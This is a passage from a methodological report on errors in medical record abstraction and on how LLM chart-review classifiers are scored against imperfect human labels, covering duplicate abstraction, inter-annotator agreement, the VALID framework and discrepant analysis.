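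The papers are also old, dating from 1978 to 2008. Garza and colleagues stopped at 2008 because later papers, published as researchers moved to electronic forms, rarely reported both an error rate and how the team had collected the data. Error rates may be lower today because an electronic form can reject an impossible value as the abstractor types it, though it will still accept a plausible wrong value, such as the date of the wrong scan.

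The error rate per field differs from the error rate per case because one patient may have dozens of fields, which can hold a date, a dose or a yes/no answer. If a form has 20 fields and each is wrong 6.57% of the time, independently of the others, about 74% of patients will have at least one wrong entry, though the diagnosis may still be right for nearly all of them.

A field error rate also doesn't show how many cases an abstractor misses. The abstractor in the last section misses 10% of the cases but is wrong on only 1.2% of the notes. The correction formulas require separate rates for misses and false positives, so the 6.57% figure can't be used in them. Few of the pooled papers reported recall and specificity.

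### A lower rate, and what it divides by

A later project, described in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022), had much lower rates. Thirty US sites abstracted the records of about 1,800 newborns with withdrawal from opioids they were exposed to in the womb. All abstractors first trained on a common guideline. At each site, a second abstractor then re-read the first three charts, and after that one random chart in every 25, without seeing the original entries. A program listed every difference, and the two abstractors looked up each disputed value in the record during a video call with staff from the coordinating center. They counted an error only if the original entry was wrong.

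The 215 re-read charts produced 2,394 differences, and 573 of these were errors in the original entries. The error rate depends on which fields are included in the total. The form had up to 312 fields, nearly half of them about medicines, and many stay empty for any one infant. Leaving these fields blank is easy, but including them in the total counts each one as a correct answer and lowers the error rate.

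| | Share of all 48,880 fields | Share of the 18,843 filled fields |
|---|---|---|
| 573 errors in the original entries | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 2,394 differences between abstractors | 4.9% | 12.7% |

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, estimated the error rate at each site and then pooled the estimates, which gave 1.04% of all fields and 2.57% of filled ones. They compared these figures with the 6.57% average from older papers and credited the training and checks for the lower rates. But counting every difference as an error and ignoring empty fields would have given 12.7% for the same charts, about twice the older average. The older papers followed no common counting rule, so some of the gap may come from how errors were counted.

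Training and checks probably explain some of it too, but the project had no sites without them for comparison. Several abstractors were nurses who already knew these patients and the local records. The error rate in filled fields fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks, as one would expect if abstractors were learning. However, only the larger sites had enough patients to reach the later rounds.

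### Re-abstraction by new people

In *Internal validation protocol for large collaborative clinical data sets*, Cole, Gossage and colleagues (2026) re-abstracted part of CONGRESS, a database of 1,673 patients treated for early cancer of the esophagus or stomach. Trainees at 28 centers had collected the original data. The team drew a random 20% of patients from each center that had contributed more than 30. New abstractors, all specialist surgical trainees with written guidelines, filled in the same form from the original records without seeing the earlier entries. Two centers could not take part because they had lost the keys that linked anonymous entries to patients. The team compared the original and new entries for 302 patients from 13 centers.

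Agreement on the 17 items ranged from 82.5% to 98.7%, with a median of 92.3%. The two readings differed in about 9% of all 3,320 comparisons. The abstractors agreed on the main treatment for 96.3% of patients but on the clinical stage of the cancer for only 83.4%. The paper's table reports the lowest agreement, 82.5%, for a score of the patient's other illnesses, but its text reports that figure for the clinical stage of the tumor.

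Simple items had errors as well. The two readings differed on sex for 14 of the 302 patients, and on age by more than a year for 47. Copying a patient's sex takes no clinical judgment, so some of these differences are probably typing errors or entries matched to the wrong patient.

Cole and colleagues did not go back to the records to find out which reading was right, so their figures measure disagreement rather than error. Disagreement does set a lower limit on error, because when a question has one right answer and two readings differ, at least one of them is wrong. The readings disagreed on 9.4% of the answers, so they were wrong at least 4.7% of the time on average, and more if they sometimes made the same mistake. The differences had no consistent direction (neither reading tended to give higher stages, for example), which suggests carelessness more than a change in how people understood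 the rules.

Koevorden and colleagues found much more disagreement while testing an LLM. Two physicians extracted 29 categories of information from 1,482 pages on 60 patients with head and neck cancer, and disagreed on 29% of the values (95% confidence interval 25% to 33%). The physicians may have differed partly in how much they wrote down, since experts comparing the LLM's answers with the physicians' consensus needed categories for answers that were incomplete or contained too much. If every value had one right answer, which is doubtful here, the physicians would have been wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average.

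A Dutch registry of surgery for cancers of the esophagus and stomach did far better. *Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry* (van de Sanden, Nielen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 discrepancies in 4,860 values, or 1.5%. The registry has built-in checks, and independent employees of the national cancer registry make most of the entries. The checking was also less strict than in CONGRESS. One physician compared existing entries with the record, spending about seven minutes per patient on 27 items, and nobody re-checked that physician's work. An existing entry can sway a reader just as a model's suggestion can, so 1.5% is probably an underestimate.

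### Causes

Zozus and colleagues compiled a list of 292 factors said to affect abstraction accuracy from 155 papers. Two panels of experienced abstractors reviewed the most frequently mentioned factors, along with some new suggestions, and upheld 88. The only studies that had tested any of these factors dated from 1977 and 1989, so the list is based mostly on experience. The re-abstraction studies provide examples of some of the factors.

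**Overlooked text.** Abstractors miss things when they read only part of a record, and the panels advised reading everything from the relevant period before filling in any fields. Sometimes a document isn't in the record yet. In the Dutch registry, the field recording whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumor was marked "missing" for 12 patients, although their pathology reports showed that all margins were clear. The team suspects that staff had completed the entries before the reports arrived. Clinicians also tend to leave out normal findings, so the abstractor has to decide whether a finding that isn't mentioned was absent.

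Some errors come from ambiguous rules. The Dutch registry asks for the number of days in intensive care. Some people entering data counted only the first stay, while others added the days after a readmission, as the registry intended. In the newborn project, checks showed that ambiguous wording in the guideline had caused some errors, and the team rewrote it during the study.

There is weak evidence that abstractors make more errors when facts are scattered over many documents. Newborns treated without drugs had errors in 3.6% of their filled fields, compared with 2.6% for those who received drugs. Drug doses usually had a fixed place in the electronic record, while descriptions of other care could be in any of several notes. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for similarity within sites. The panels accepted conflicting entries in a record as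 a cause of error, but they were divided on whether narrative text itself lowers accuracy. On a five-point scale of agreement, research abstractors averaged 4.2 and registry abstractors 3.3.

**Judgment about timing.** Zozus and colleagues list the onset of pain and the start of a procedure among the facts that abstractors record less accurately. They recommend defining such items tightly or leaving them out. One doctor's note may say the pain began "last night" and another's "about 12 hours ago", and the abstractor has to turn these into a time. Even age at diagnosis requires someone to choose a date of diagnosis and subtract the date of birth. Cole and colleagues had heard of so many problems with age at diagnosis that they allowed a year's difference in either direction.

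**Fatigue and interruptions.** The evidence that fatigue and interruptions cause errors is indirect. Panel members named interruptions and lack of time as causes, though none of the 155 papers had mentioned interruptions. Tiredness is also a likely cause when abstracting one participant's records takes an average of 13.8 hours, as it did in the Seattle dementia study, but none of the re-abstraction studies compared errors early and late in a working day.

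### Slips and ambiguity

A slip is a mistake that the abstractor would recognize on seeing the passage again. Having a second abstractor read the same chart is a good way to catch slips. If two abstractors each slip on 5% of yes/no questions, independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of the questions and make the same slip on only 0.25%. A reviewer who checks the disputed answers against the chart can then correct nearly all the errors.

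A second review doesn't help when the record or the rule supports both answers. Suppose a note reads "possible infarction" and abstractors must record whether the patient had one. Two abstractors may disagree, and the final label may depend on who adjudicates. The chosen label is no more correct than the rejected one. A rule that "possible" counts as "no" would make abstractors agree, but the label would reflect a convention.

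Opinions differ on whether clinical training makes abstractors' mistakes more or less common. Some of the papers that Zozus and colleagues read argued that abstractors should be registered nurses, because nurses know where to look and what the language means. Others raised the concern that people with clinical knowledge interpret the record instead of following the rules. The panels rejected a requirement that abstractors be nurses, though members who were nurses were much more likely to support it.

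To learn how many disagreements are slips, someone has to look at the reasons for them. Gatto and colleagues do this in the dementia study, where a second reading of 5% of charts is meant to find abstractors who need more training and rules that need rewriting. Van de Sanden and colleagues sorted their 75 discrepancies by cause. Twenty were wrong entries and 16 were omitted values that were in the record, and a second look would correct most of these. Another 14 came from misunderstood definitions, and the registry has since rewritten its instructions on intensive care days. The remaining 25 had other causes.

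The least reliable item in the Dutch check was the anesthetist's grade of how ill a patient is before surgery. The registry's grade differed from the one in the anesthetist's report for 17 of 180 patients, and was lower for 10 of those 17. Random errors would be split more evenly between higher and lower grades, although with so few patients chance could also produce this result.

Agreement can vary widely between conditions even when the same people read the same charts. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, two research nurses used written definitions to look for 30 conditions in 50 charts. Their kappa ranged from −0.04 to 1.00. The team had already dropped the category "other neurological disorders" because its definition was too vague to apply. But a low kappa doesn't prove that a definition is vague, because a few slips on a rare condition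 can also produce one. If each nurse had found a condition in two charts, with none in common, kappa would have been −0.04.

To, Estrabillo and colleagues (2008), in *Examining intra-rater and inter-rater response agreement*, had ten abstractors re-read 110 charts from an asthma program and read eight invented charts. Kappa was above 0.61 for 27 of 33 items when the same person, or someone from the same center, re-read a real chart, but for only 10 items when different abstractors read the invented charts. Each center may have settled unclear points in its own way, so that its abstractors agreed with one another but not with those at other centers. To and colleagues instead suspect that the content of the invented charts explains the lower agreement. Kappa is also very unstable with only eight charts.

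### What a second reading can detect

Most projects re-read only a sample of charts. *The National Swedish Lymphoma Register* describes a target of 600 patients, 15% of those diagnosed in 2016 and 2017, with a local physician or nurse doing the second reading at each hospital. *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)*, the plan for a later trial in newborns, has each site re-abstract a few charts per study period, and only for the items that matter most to the results. A sample can show how common errors are and which rules cause trouble. Errors in the other charts remain uncorrected, so the project's reference labels still contain errors at roughly the rate found in the sample.

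Even a full second reading detects only errors where the two readers disagree. In the newborn project, nobody checked the values on which both abstractors agreed, so the 573 errors exclude any that both made, for instance by misreading the guideline in the same way.

Having one abstractor read the same chart twice has the same weakness, since people can repeat their own mistakes. In *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study*, Gianinazzi, Rueegg and colleagues (2015) therefore planned to compare an abstractor's reading with their own earlier reading, a colleague's reading, and a gold standard, as part of their work on childhood cancer in Switzerland.

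A test chart with known answers can expose a misunderstanding that all abstractors share, because they would all get the same item wrong. For *Substance-Related Acute Toxicity Deaths in Canada From 2016 to 2017*, investigators wrote a fictitious death investigation file. Several team members who were not collecting data abstracted it independently, then the team agreed on the right answers. Each abstractor had to complete the file before starting work, halfway through, and at the end. However, a test file covers only the difficulties its writers thought of, and the agreed answers could also be based on a misreading.

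Abstractors can't recover a fact that the clinician never wrote down, even if several of them read the chart. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality* compares what abstractors find in the chart with reports of the visit from standardized patients, who are people trained to present a set complaint to a doctor.

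## Comparing the classifier with a second abstractor

Few projects know their abstractors' true error rates, but they can measure how well a second person does on the same test as the classifier. In duplicate abstraction, two people abstract the same charts without seeing each other's answers. The evaluators use one person's answers as the reference and score both the other person and the classifier against them. The other person's score serves as a human baseline.

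In the hospital with 10,000 notes, the abstractor's wrong labels lowered the classifier's apparent recall to 63%. They also lower the score of a second abstractor. If that person has the same error rates as the first (90% recall and 99% specificity) and errs independently, the scores are:

| | True recall | Apparent recall | True precision | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95% | 63% | 39% | 36% |
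| Second abstractor | 90% | 59% | 65% | 59% |

The apparent scores are all too low, but they rank the classifier and the second abstractor correctly on both measures. Someone who saw only the classifier's 63% would probably reject it for missing too many cases. Since the second abstractor scored only 59%, the classifier's low score is more likely due to poor labels or a hard task.

Human scores can be this low in practice. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people used the same instructions as the LLM to decide whether each of 199 records of research papers named a relevant cohort, a group of people whom researchers follow over time. The second person had an F1 of 0.693 when scored against the first. An LLM with that score would have done as well as the second person, even though the score looks weak on its own.

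Aaron Cohen, an oncologist at the health data company Flatiron Health, gives a practical reason for the design in an interview for *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025). He argues that most people don't know how to interpret a recall of 80%, but they understand a score within five percentage points of an expert's.

### Matching a person and being right

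A classifier can score as well as a second abstractor and still be wrong about many patients. Older papers report abstraction errors in 6.57% of fields on average, so the human baseline may be poor. The comparison can also be unfair because two abstractors trained from the same manual tend to make the same errors.

Suppose the first abstractor wrongly marks 98 non-cases as cases because an old diagnosis was copied from note to note, and the second abstractor makes the same errors. The second abstractor's apparent recall rises to 94%. A classifier that finds more of the true cases (95%) than the second abstractor, and correctly leaves those 98 notes unflagged, has an apparent recall of only 62%.

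Shared errors can raise an LLM's score too, especially if its instructions come from the abstractors' manual. Flatiron writes its LLM's instructions this way, and Cohen told Borfitz that the LLM tends to struggle on the same cases as people. If the manual contains a bad rule, the LLM and both abstractors may apply it, and both scores will be high.

The result also depends on who the second abstractor is. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) had oncologists reconstruct the drug treatment of 100 patients with breast cancer, whose charts had a median length of about 3,100 pages. The researchers then scored a second oncologist, four LLMs and a group of research coordinators against the first oncologist, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A "line"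 of therapy is one course of treatment with a particular set of drugs.

| Scored against the first oncologist | Drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two best LLMs | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.77 and 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The LLMs did better than the coordinators but worse than the second oncologist, clearly so on lines of therapy. The coordinators had done their abstraction in 2022, before the study, while the oncologists used the study's own definitions, which may explain some of the gap between the coordinators and the second oncologist.

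The two best LLMs agreed with each other on drugs (0.96) more than either agreed with the oncologist. Both received the same extracts from each chart, so if the search step missed a passage, neither could use it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

The oncologists also made mistakes. In a separate group of 97 patients, expert abstraction identified 11 cancer recurrences, while each of the two leading LLMs reported 13. Dickerson and colleagues traced one discrepancy to an expert's error and the other to the LLMs. Scoring the LLMs against the expert abstraction counts both as false positives.

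### The VALID framework

*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes duplicate abstraction in a broader set of checks called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026) summarizes the journal version, published in March 2026. The framework's authors work for Flatiron, which sells datasets extracted from cancer patients' records. One of them, Cohen, writes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (2025) that one reason for developing VALID was to assure clients that the data suit their purposes.

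VALID's first part is duplicate abstraction, done separately for each variable, such as the date of diagnosis. The second is a set of automated checks for impossible or implausible combinations. In the third, researchers repeat a known analysis with the LLM's data and see whether the result matches one from human-abstracted or outside data. Cohen explains that accuracy on single variables isn't enough, because a date that is only a few days off can put a patient's treatments in the wrong order, and small errors in several variables can add up to a biased result.

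Two Flatiron teams applied VALID to prostate cancer in 2026. Ward, Qian and colleagues used US records in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model...*, and Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues used UK records in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy...*.

| | Ward and colleagues (US) | Lhoste and colleagues (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the LLM's dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients with duplicate abstraction | 349 to 500 | 587 |
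| LLM's F1 against abstractors': first diagnosis and date | 2.10% lower | within 2.6 points |
| LLM's F1 against abstractors': spread of the cancer and date | 2.11% lower | within 2.3 points |
| LLM's F1 against abstractors': whether the cancer resists hormone treatment | 0.52% lower | not reported |

These gaps are small, but neither team reports the F1 scores or a confidence interval for the gaps. Two points below 95% is a very different result from two points below 70%. Chance can also shift the gaps considerably in samples of this size. For example, if only the LLM or only the abstractor matches the reference for 10% of 400 patients, a two-point difference between their match rates has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5 points.

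Two F1 scores can also be close when the numbers of missed cases differ. An abstractor with 90% recall and 90% precision has an F1 of 0.90. An LLM with 82% recall and 98% precision has an F1 of 0.89, but it misses 18 of every 100 cases, while the abstractor misses 10. Flatiron does report recall elsewhere. In a breast cancer evaluation that Borfitz describes, the LLM's recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over than for younger patients.

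The automated checks found few problems. In the UK data, 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had a record of surgery to remove the prostate, which doctors rarely perform at that stage. Among patients whose cancer had come back and spread, the figure was 15.2%. In the US data, the share of patients with more than one line of treatment at an earlier stage of the disease was 3.3% higher in the LLM's dataset than in the human one.

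The repeated analyses also agreed well. Among US patients whose first treatment for resistant, widespread cancer was a common type of hormone-blocking drug, median survival was 25.3 months in the LLM's data and 24.4 months in the human data. Lhoste and colleagues compared the LLM's data with the national cancer registry, which is a more independent check. One-year survival for patients at the most advanced stage was 85.4% in the LLM's data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had spread by the time of diagnosis was 18.6% in the LLM's data and 16.4% in the registry, though the two sources don't cover the same patients.

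A matching survival curve is weak evidence that an LLM has extracted treatment history accurately. In the breast cancer study by Dickerson and colleagues, median survival was 78.2 months in the experts' data and in the data from each of the two best LLMs, even though the LLMs reconstructed many lines of therapy differently. Survival estimates depend mainly on the date of diagnosis and the end of follow-up, so errors in treatment history hardly affect them. Other results varied more. In the experts' data, patients with hormone receptor-negative cancer had 1.86 times the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). The LLMs' data gave 1.66 and 1.60, with intervals that included 1, so a researcher using them could not have ruled out equal risks.

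Flatiron Health has also used VALID to evaluate an LLM that looks for worsening cancer in the records of patients with 14 types of cancer. The LLM and a human abstractor had similar F1 scores when each was compared with a second abstractor. According to Borfitz, results were weaker for melanoma, liver cancer and endometrial cancer. The LLM had trouble distinguishing tests that first established advanced disease from signs that the disease was getting worse.

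### Registry questions, from easy to hard

A classifier can score close to a person overall and still do badly on some questions. Matheson and colleagues tested this with a heart registry of 232 questions. In the main part of their study, LLMs answered the questions that applied to each of 25 patients, giving 4,214 observations. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 for complex questions and Haiku 3.5 for simpler ones. For nearly every question, the LLM saw only the document types that abstractors had selected as relevant.

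The LLM's answer matched the abstractors' consensus exactly in 87% of observations and partially in 2%. It was wrong in 9%, and the LLM gave no answer in 1%. The two abstractors had agreed with each other on about 98%.

Before this part of the study, the abstractors had sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required. For the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, the LLM's mean accuracy was 91.5%, counting partial matches as correct:

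| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether a condition was present | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and other measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The timing figure averages only four questions, with accuracies from 20% to 88%. Of these, the LLM did worst on the patient's time of arrival, which the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may all record differently. Among the interpretive questions, it was right only 12% of the time about why the patient had come to the catheterization laboratory, where doctors examine and treat the heart's arteries. On yes/no questions, its accuracy was 100% for diabetes but 68% for a past heart attack, which a note may mention only because the patient reported it.

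The LLM's instructions were to decline whenever it wasn't confident, but it declined only 4.9% of timing questions. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on the LLM to pass its likely mistakes to a person.

Matheson and colleagues did not record human agreement by category, so there is no human baseline for the hard questions, but the overall agreement of 98% limits how low it could be. That figure leaves about 84 disputed observations. Even if all of them were among the roughly 600 answers to interpretive and timing questions, the abstractors would have agreed on about 86% of those answers. The LLM's accuracy on the same 26 questions averaged 74%, so disagreement between experts can't explain all of its errors. This supports the team's view that the main difficulty is reconciling conflicting documents. For timing alone, which has about 100 answers, the overall figure is almost no help, because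 all 84 disputes could be among them.

Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study and employs the abstractors, and the other two advise it.

### Physicians scored against their own consensus

LLMs did much better in Chen (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. Twelve LLMs answered 10 yes/no questions about each of 100 patients at a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Three specialists answered the same questions separately, then met to agree on the reference labels. Their initial answers matched these labels 96.2% of the time on average. Five LLMs scored higher, up to 97.5%, and two scored 95.5%, which was not significantly lower. The other five did significantly worse.

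The tasks differ enough to explain most of the contrast with the registry. Each patient in the lung study had one note, and the instructions defined what counted as a "yes". On the registry's yes/no questions about conditions, the LLM scored 94.9%, close to the lung results. The lung study also had a hard question, whether the patient's breathing symptoms had worsened, and most LLMs scored between 80% and 90% on it. Some notes listed more coughing in one section and "clinically stable" in another.

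Chen acknowledges that scoring the specialists against a consensus they had helped to form inflated their results. How much they gained depends on how often they were wrong. Suppose that three physicians each err independently at the same rate and that the majority answer becomes the label. A physician then loses a point only when the other two both disagree. An outsider with the same error rate, such as an LLM, has no vote and scores lower:

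| True error rate | Physician's score | Score of an equally good outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 73.8% |
| 50% (guessing) | 75.0% | 50.0% |

At the specialists' overall level, the advantage is about half a point, which hardly affects the finding that seven LLMs kept up with them. On the symptom question, it could be several points. The calculation is approximate because the specialists reached consensus in a meeting, where a senior or persuasive colleague can outweigh a majority. If all three specialists misread a rule in the same way, their advantage over an LLM that reads it correctly would be larger.

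The registry's 98% isn't a fair human baseline either, because it measures agreement between two people, while the LLM's score measures agreement with their consensus. If each dispute ended with one of the two original answers, the abstractors would match the consensus about 99% of the time on average. Duplicate abstraction avoids this problem because the person who provides the baseline doesn't help create the reference.

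### Agreement as a ceiling

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators, the people who label text, as the highest score a program can reach. Under this assumption, a classifier that matches the human baseline has no room to improve. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote versions of this claim from six papers. None of the six cites a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one.

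The claim is partly right, because a classifier can't predict random slips and so can't reliably score 100% against labels that contain them. But the limit is higher than the agreement rate. If two annotators each slip independently on 10% of yes/no questions, they agree on 82%, because they disagree whenever only one of them slips. A perfect classifier makes no slips, so it matches each annotator on 90%. A more defensible claim, from one of the quoted papers, is that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Near the limit, evaluators can't easily tell a better classifier from one that happens to repeat more of the labels' errors.

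In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two artificial annotators labeled items at random, with the probability of "yes" depending on one feature of the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, and then the model and the annotators labeled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

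The model agrees with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other because it is consistent. Suppose each annotator independently labels a certain kind of note "yes" 70% of the time. They agree with each other on 58% of such notes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always labels them "yes" agrees with each annotator on 70%.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulations more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", made their answers less random, and hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used. The model still beat the annotators' agreement under a wide range of conditions, including when the annotators had different thresholds. It fell short when the hidden feature mattered enough to the annotators' decisions. A classifier that reads one note is at the same disadvantage when the abstractors read the whole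 chart.

Real programs have scored higher than human agreement too. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, including programs that picked out terms in clinical notes and detected heart attacks from records. The systems' median score was 0.836, compared with a median human agreement of 0.75. Boguslav and Cohen searched specifically for such systems, so their results can't show how common they are. Most of the comparisons also used F1 for the program and kappa for the annotators. The two measures are nearly equal when annotators mark short passages in a long text, but they can differ widely for yes/no labels. If half the records are cases and each annotator mislabels 10%, the annotators' kappa is 0.64 and their F1 is 0.82. A program with an F1 of 0.75 would seem to beat them if compared with their kappa, although its F1 is lower than theirs. The simulations avoid this problem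 by using the same measure for both.

A score above human agreement doesn't prove that a classifier is right more often than people are. The simulation included the annotators' tendencies but no true answers. If abstractors usually count "possible infarction" as a heart attack, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do so every time, and its score will rise whether or not those patients had heart attacks.

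*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. This bound can't hold for every pattern of error. In the earlier example, the abstractors and the classifier all missed the same 20 cases, so measured accuracy was higher than true accuracy. When only the abstractors share a mistake, measured accuracy can be lower than true accuracy. If two abstractors misapply a rule to the same 10% of records and make no other errors, they agree on every record, but a classifier that labels every record correctly scores 90% against their labels.

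## Re-reading the records on which model and abstractor disagree

When a classifier and an abstractor disagree about a record, a reviewer can reread it and decide which was right. Researchers who did this for LLMs sometimes found that most of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. These findings are useful, but scores corrected with them can easily be too high.

### Long-term care residence in 2,087 admission notes

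Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, looked for patients who had stayed in a nursing home or similar facility in the year before they came to hospital. Up to half of these facilities' residents carry bacteria that resist several antibiotics, so hospitals want to screen them early. Often only the admission note records the stay. In one of the two hospital systems studied, the coded field for where a patient came from identified only 25 of the 76 patients whose notes mentioned such a stay.

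The team drew 1,020 notes at random from the 12 hospitals of the University of Maryland Medical System and 1,067 from intensive care patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Abstractors recorded whether each note mentioned a stay in the past 12 months, counting assisted living and short rehabilitation stays. At the Maryland system, two people read the same 50 notes, reached a kappa of 0.85 and divided the rest between them. With about 7% of notes positive, 50 notes would contain three or four cases, and a single disagreement could produce that kappa. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often one reader overlooks a case. At Hopkins, a single research assistant read each note.

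GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then classified the notes from short written instructions, giving a reason and a quotation each time. At the Maryland system it flagged 74 of the 76 positive notes and 21 others. The team read these 23 disagreements and found some recurring errors. The LLM had counted retirement communities where people live independently, for example, and recommendations for a future stay. The team rewrote the instructions to clarify what qualifies and ran them on the Hopkins notes:

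| Hopkins, revised instructions | Labeled positive | Labeled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 41 | 86 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 978 | 981 |
| Total | 48 | 1,019 | 1,067 |

The team re-read the 44 disputed notes and concluded that the LLM had been right about 35 of the 41 apparent false alarms and 2 of the 3 apparent misses. The 41 apparent false alarms were nearly half of all the flags.

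Goodman and colleagues did not recalculate the scores, so the last column below is this report's own calculation from their published counts. It counts 81 known cases, of which both the LLM and an abstractor found 45, only the LLM found 35 and only an abstractor found 1.

| | Against the original labels | After the re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's precision | 52% (45 of 86) | 93% (80 of 86) |
| LLM's recall | 94% (45 of 48) | 99% (80 of 81) |
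| Abstractors' precision | taken as 100% | 96% (46 of 48) |
| Abstractors' recall | taken as 100% | 57% (46 of 81) |

The abstractors gave the wrong label to only 37 of the 1,067 notes, or 3.5%, yet they missed 35 of the 81 known cases. Because nearly all their errors were misses, the errors lowered the LLM's apparent precision but barely changed its apparent recall.

The wrong labels also make it hard to judge the revised instructions. With the original instructions, the LLM had an apparent recall of 96% and an apparent precision of 40% at Hopkins. With the revised ones, it had three apparent misses, one more than before, but two of the three turned out to be correct answers. The extra apparent miss may therefore have been an improvement. The published counts don't show whether it was, because at Hopkins the team re-read only the disagreements from the second run.

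Goodman and colleagues say they left the scores unchanged because they had re-read only the disagreements. They add only that specificity would have been higher than the reported 96%. Their caution is justified, because nobody re-read the 978 notes that both the LLM and the abstractors left unmarked. If 1% of those were cases, the LLM would have missed about ten more, and its recall would be 88% instead of 99%.

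### Why the scores can only rise

Statisticians who evaluate laboratory tests call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. When the new test and the reference disagree on a sample, the evaluators run a third test, the resolver, and use its result in place of the reference result.

The effect on the scores follows from simple algebra. Let A be the number of records with both a flag and a positive label, B the number with only a flag, and C the number with only a positive label. Suppose the re-reading finds that x of the B records are cases after all and that y of the C records are not. Then

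precision changes from A / (A + B) to (A + x) / (A + B)

recall changes from A / (A + C) to (A + x) / (A + x + C − y)

Neither score can fall, whatever x and y are, because a label changes only when the re-reader agrees with the classifier. When the classifier and the abstractor make the same error, the classifier is scored as correct, and the error remains because nobody re-reads that record.

Re-reading the disputed notes would raise the scores even if the reviewers decided at random. If someone had tossed a coin for each disputed note at Hopkins, about half of the 41 apparent false alarms would have become correct flags, and precision would have risen from 52% to about 76%. The actual reviewers presumably did much better than that, but we can't tell from the rise in the score.

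Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has advised test makers against presenting the revised table or calculating recall and specificity from it. According to the guidance, applying a true reference standard to the disagreements can show which method is right more often, but not by how much. At Hopkins, the LLM was right on 37 disputed notes and the abstractors were right on 7. On every other note they were both right or both wrong, so the LLM made fewer mistakes overall, provided the re-reading was accurate. The share of all cases that each found is still unknown. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically don't recommend discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

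The bias can be small when the abstractor and the classifier err independently. In that version of the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 notes, a perfect re-reading of the 414 disputed notes would raise recall from 63% to 96% and precision from 36% to 40%, close to the true values of 95% and 39%. In the version where both miss the same 20 cases, the re-reading would change nothing, and recall would stay at 98% instead of the true 88%. Discrepant analysis is risky for chart review because chart review is closer to the second version.

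Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that resolving only the disagreements always raises the scores but doesn't always move them further from the truth. In their invented example, the new test's apparent recall is 90% and its true recall is about 96%. Resolving the disagreements would give 99%, which is too high but closer than 90%. An evaluator who has re-read only the disagreements cannot tell whether the original or the resolved score is closer to the truth.

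### Re-reading some of the agreements

The remedy is to re-read some of the records on which the classifier and the abstractor agree. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics for a design in which the resolver tests a random sample from each of the four cells. The share of cases in each sample, multiplied by the size of the cell, gives an estimate of the cases in that cell. In their example the resolver tests 200 samples per cell:

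| | Records | Cases in the sample | Estimated cases in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Only the reference positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Both negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test found 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 cases, which gives the recall of 96%. Discrepant analysis would count all 1,800 shared positives as cases and leave out the 60 cases that both methods missed. The design needs 800 resolver tests, while applying the resolver to a random sample would take about 1,450 for the same precision. The design assumes that the resolver is always right, but not that the two methods err independently.

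Abstractors at Hopkins averaged 2.5 minutes per note. At that rate, re-reading the 45 agreed positives would take under two hours, so a project could read them all. The 978 agreed negatives would take about 41 hours, so a random sample is more practical, although a small one may contain no cases.

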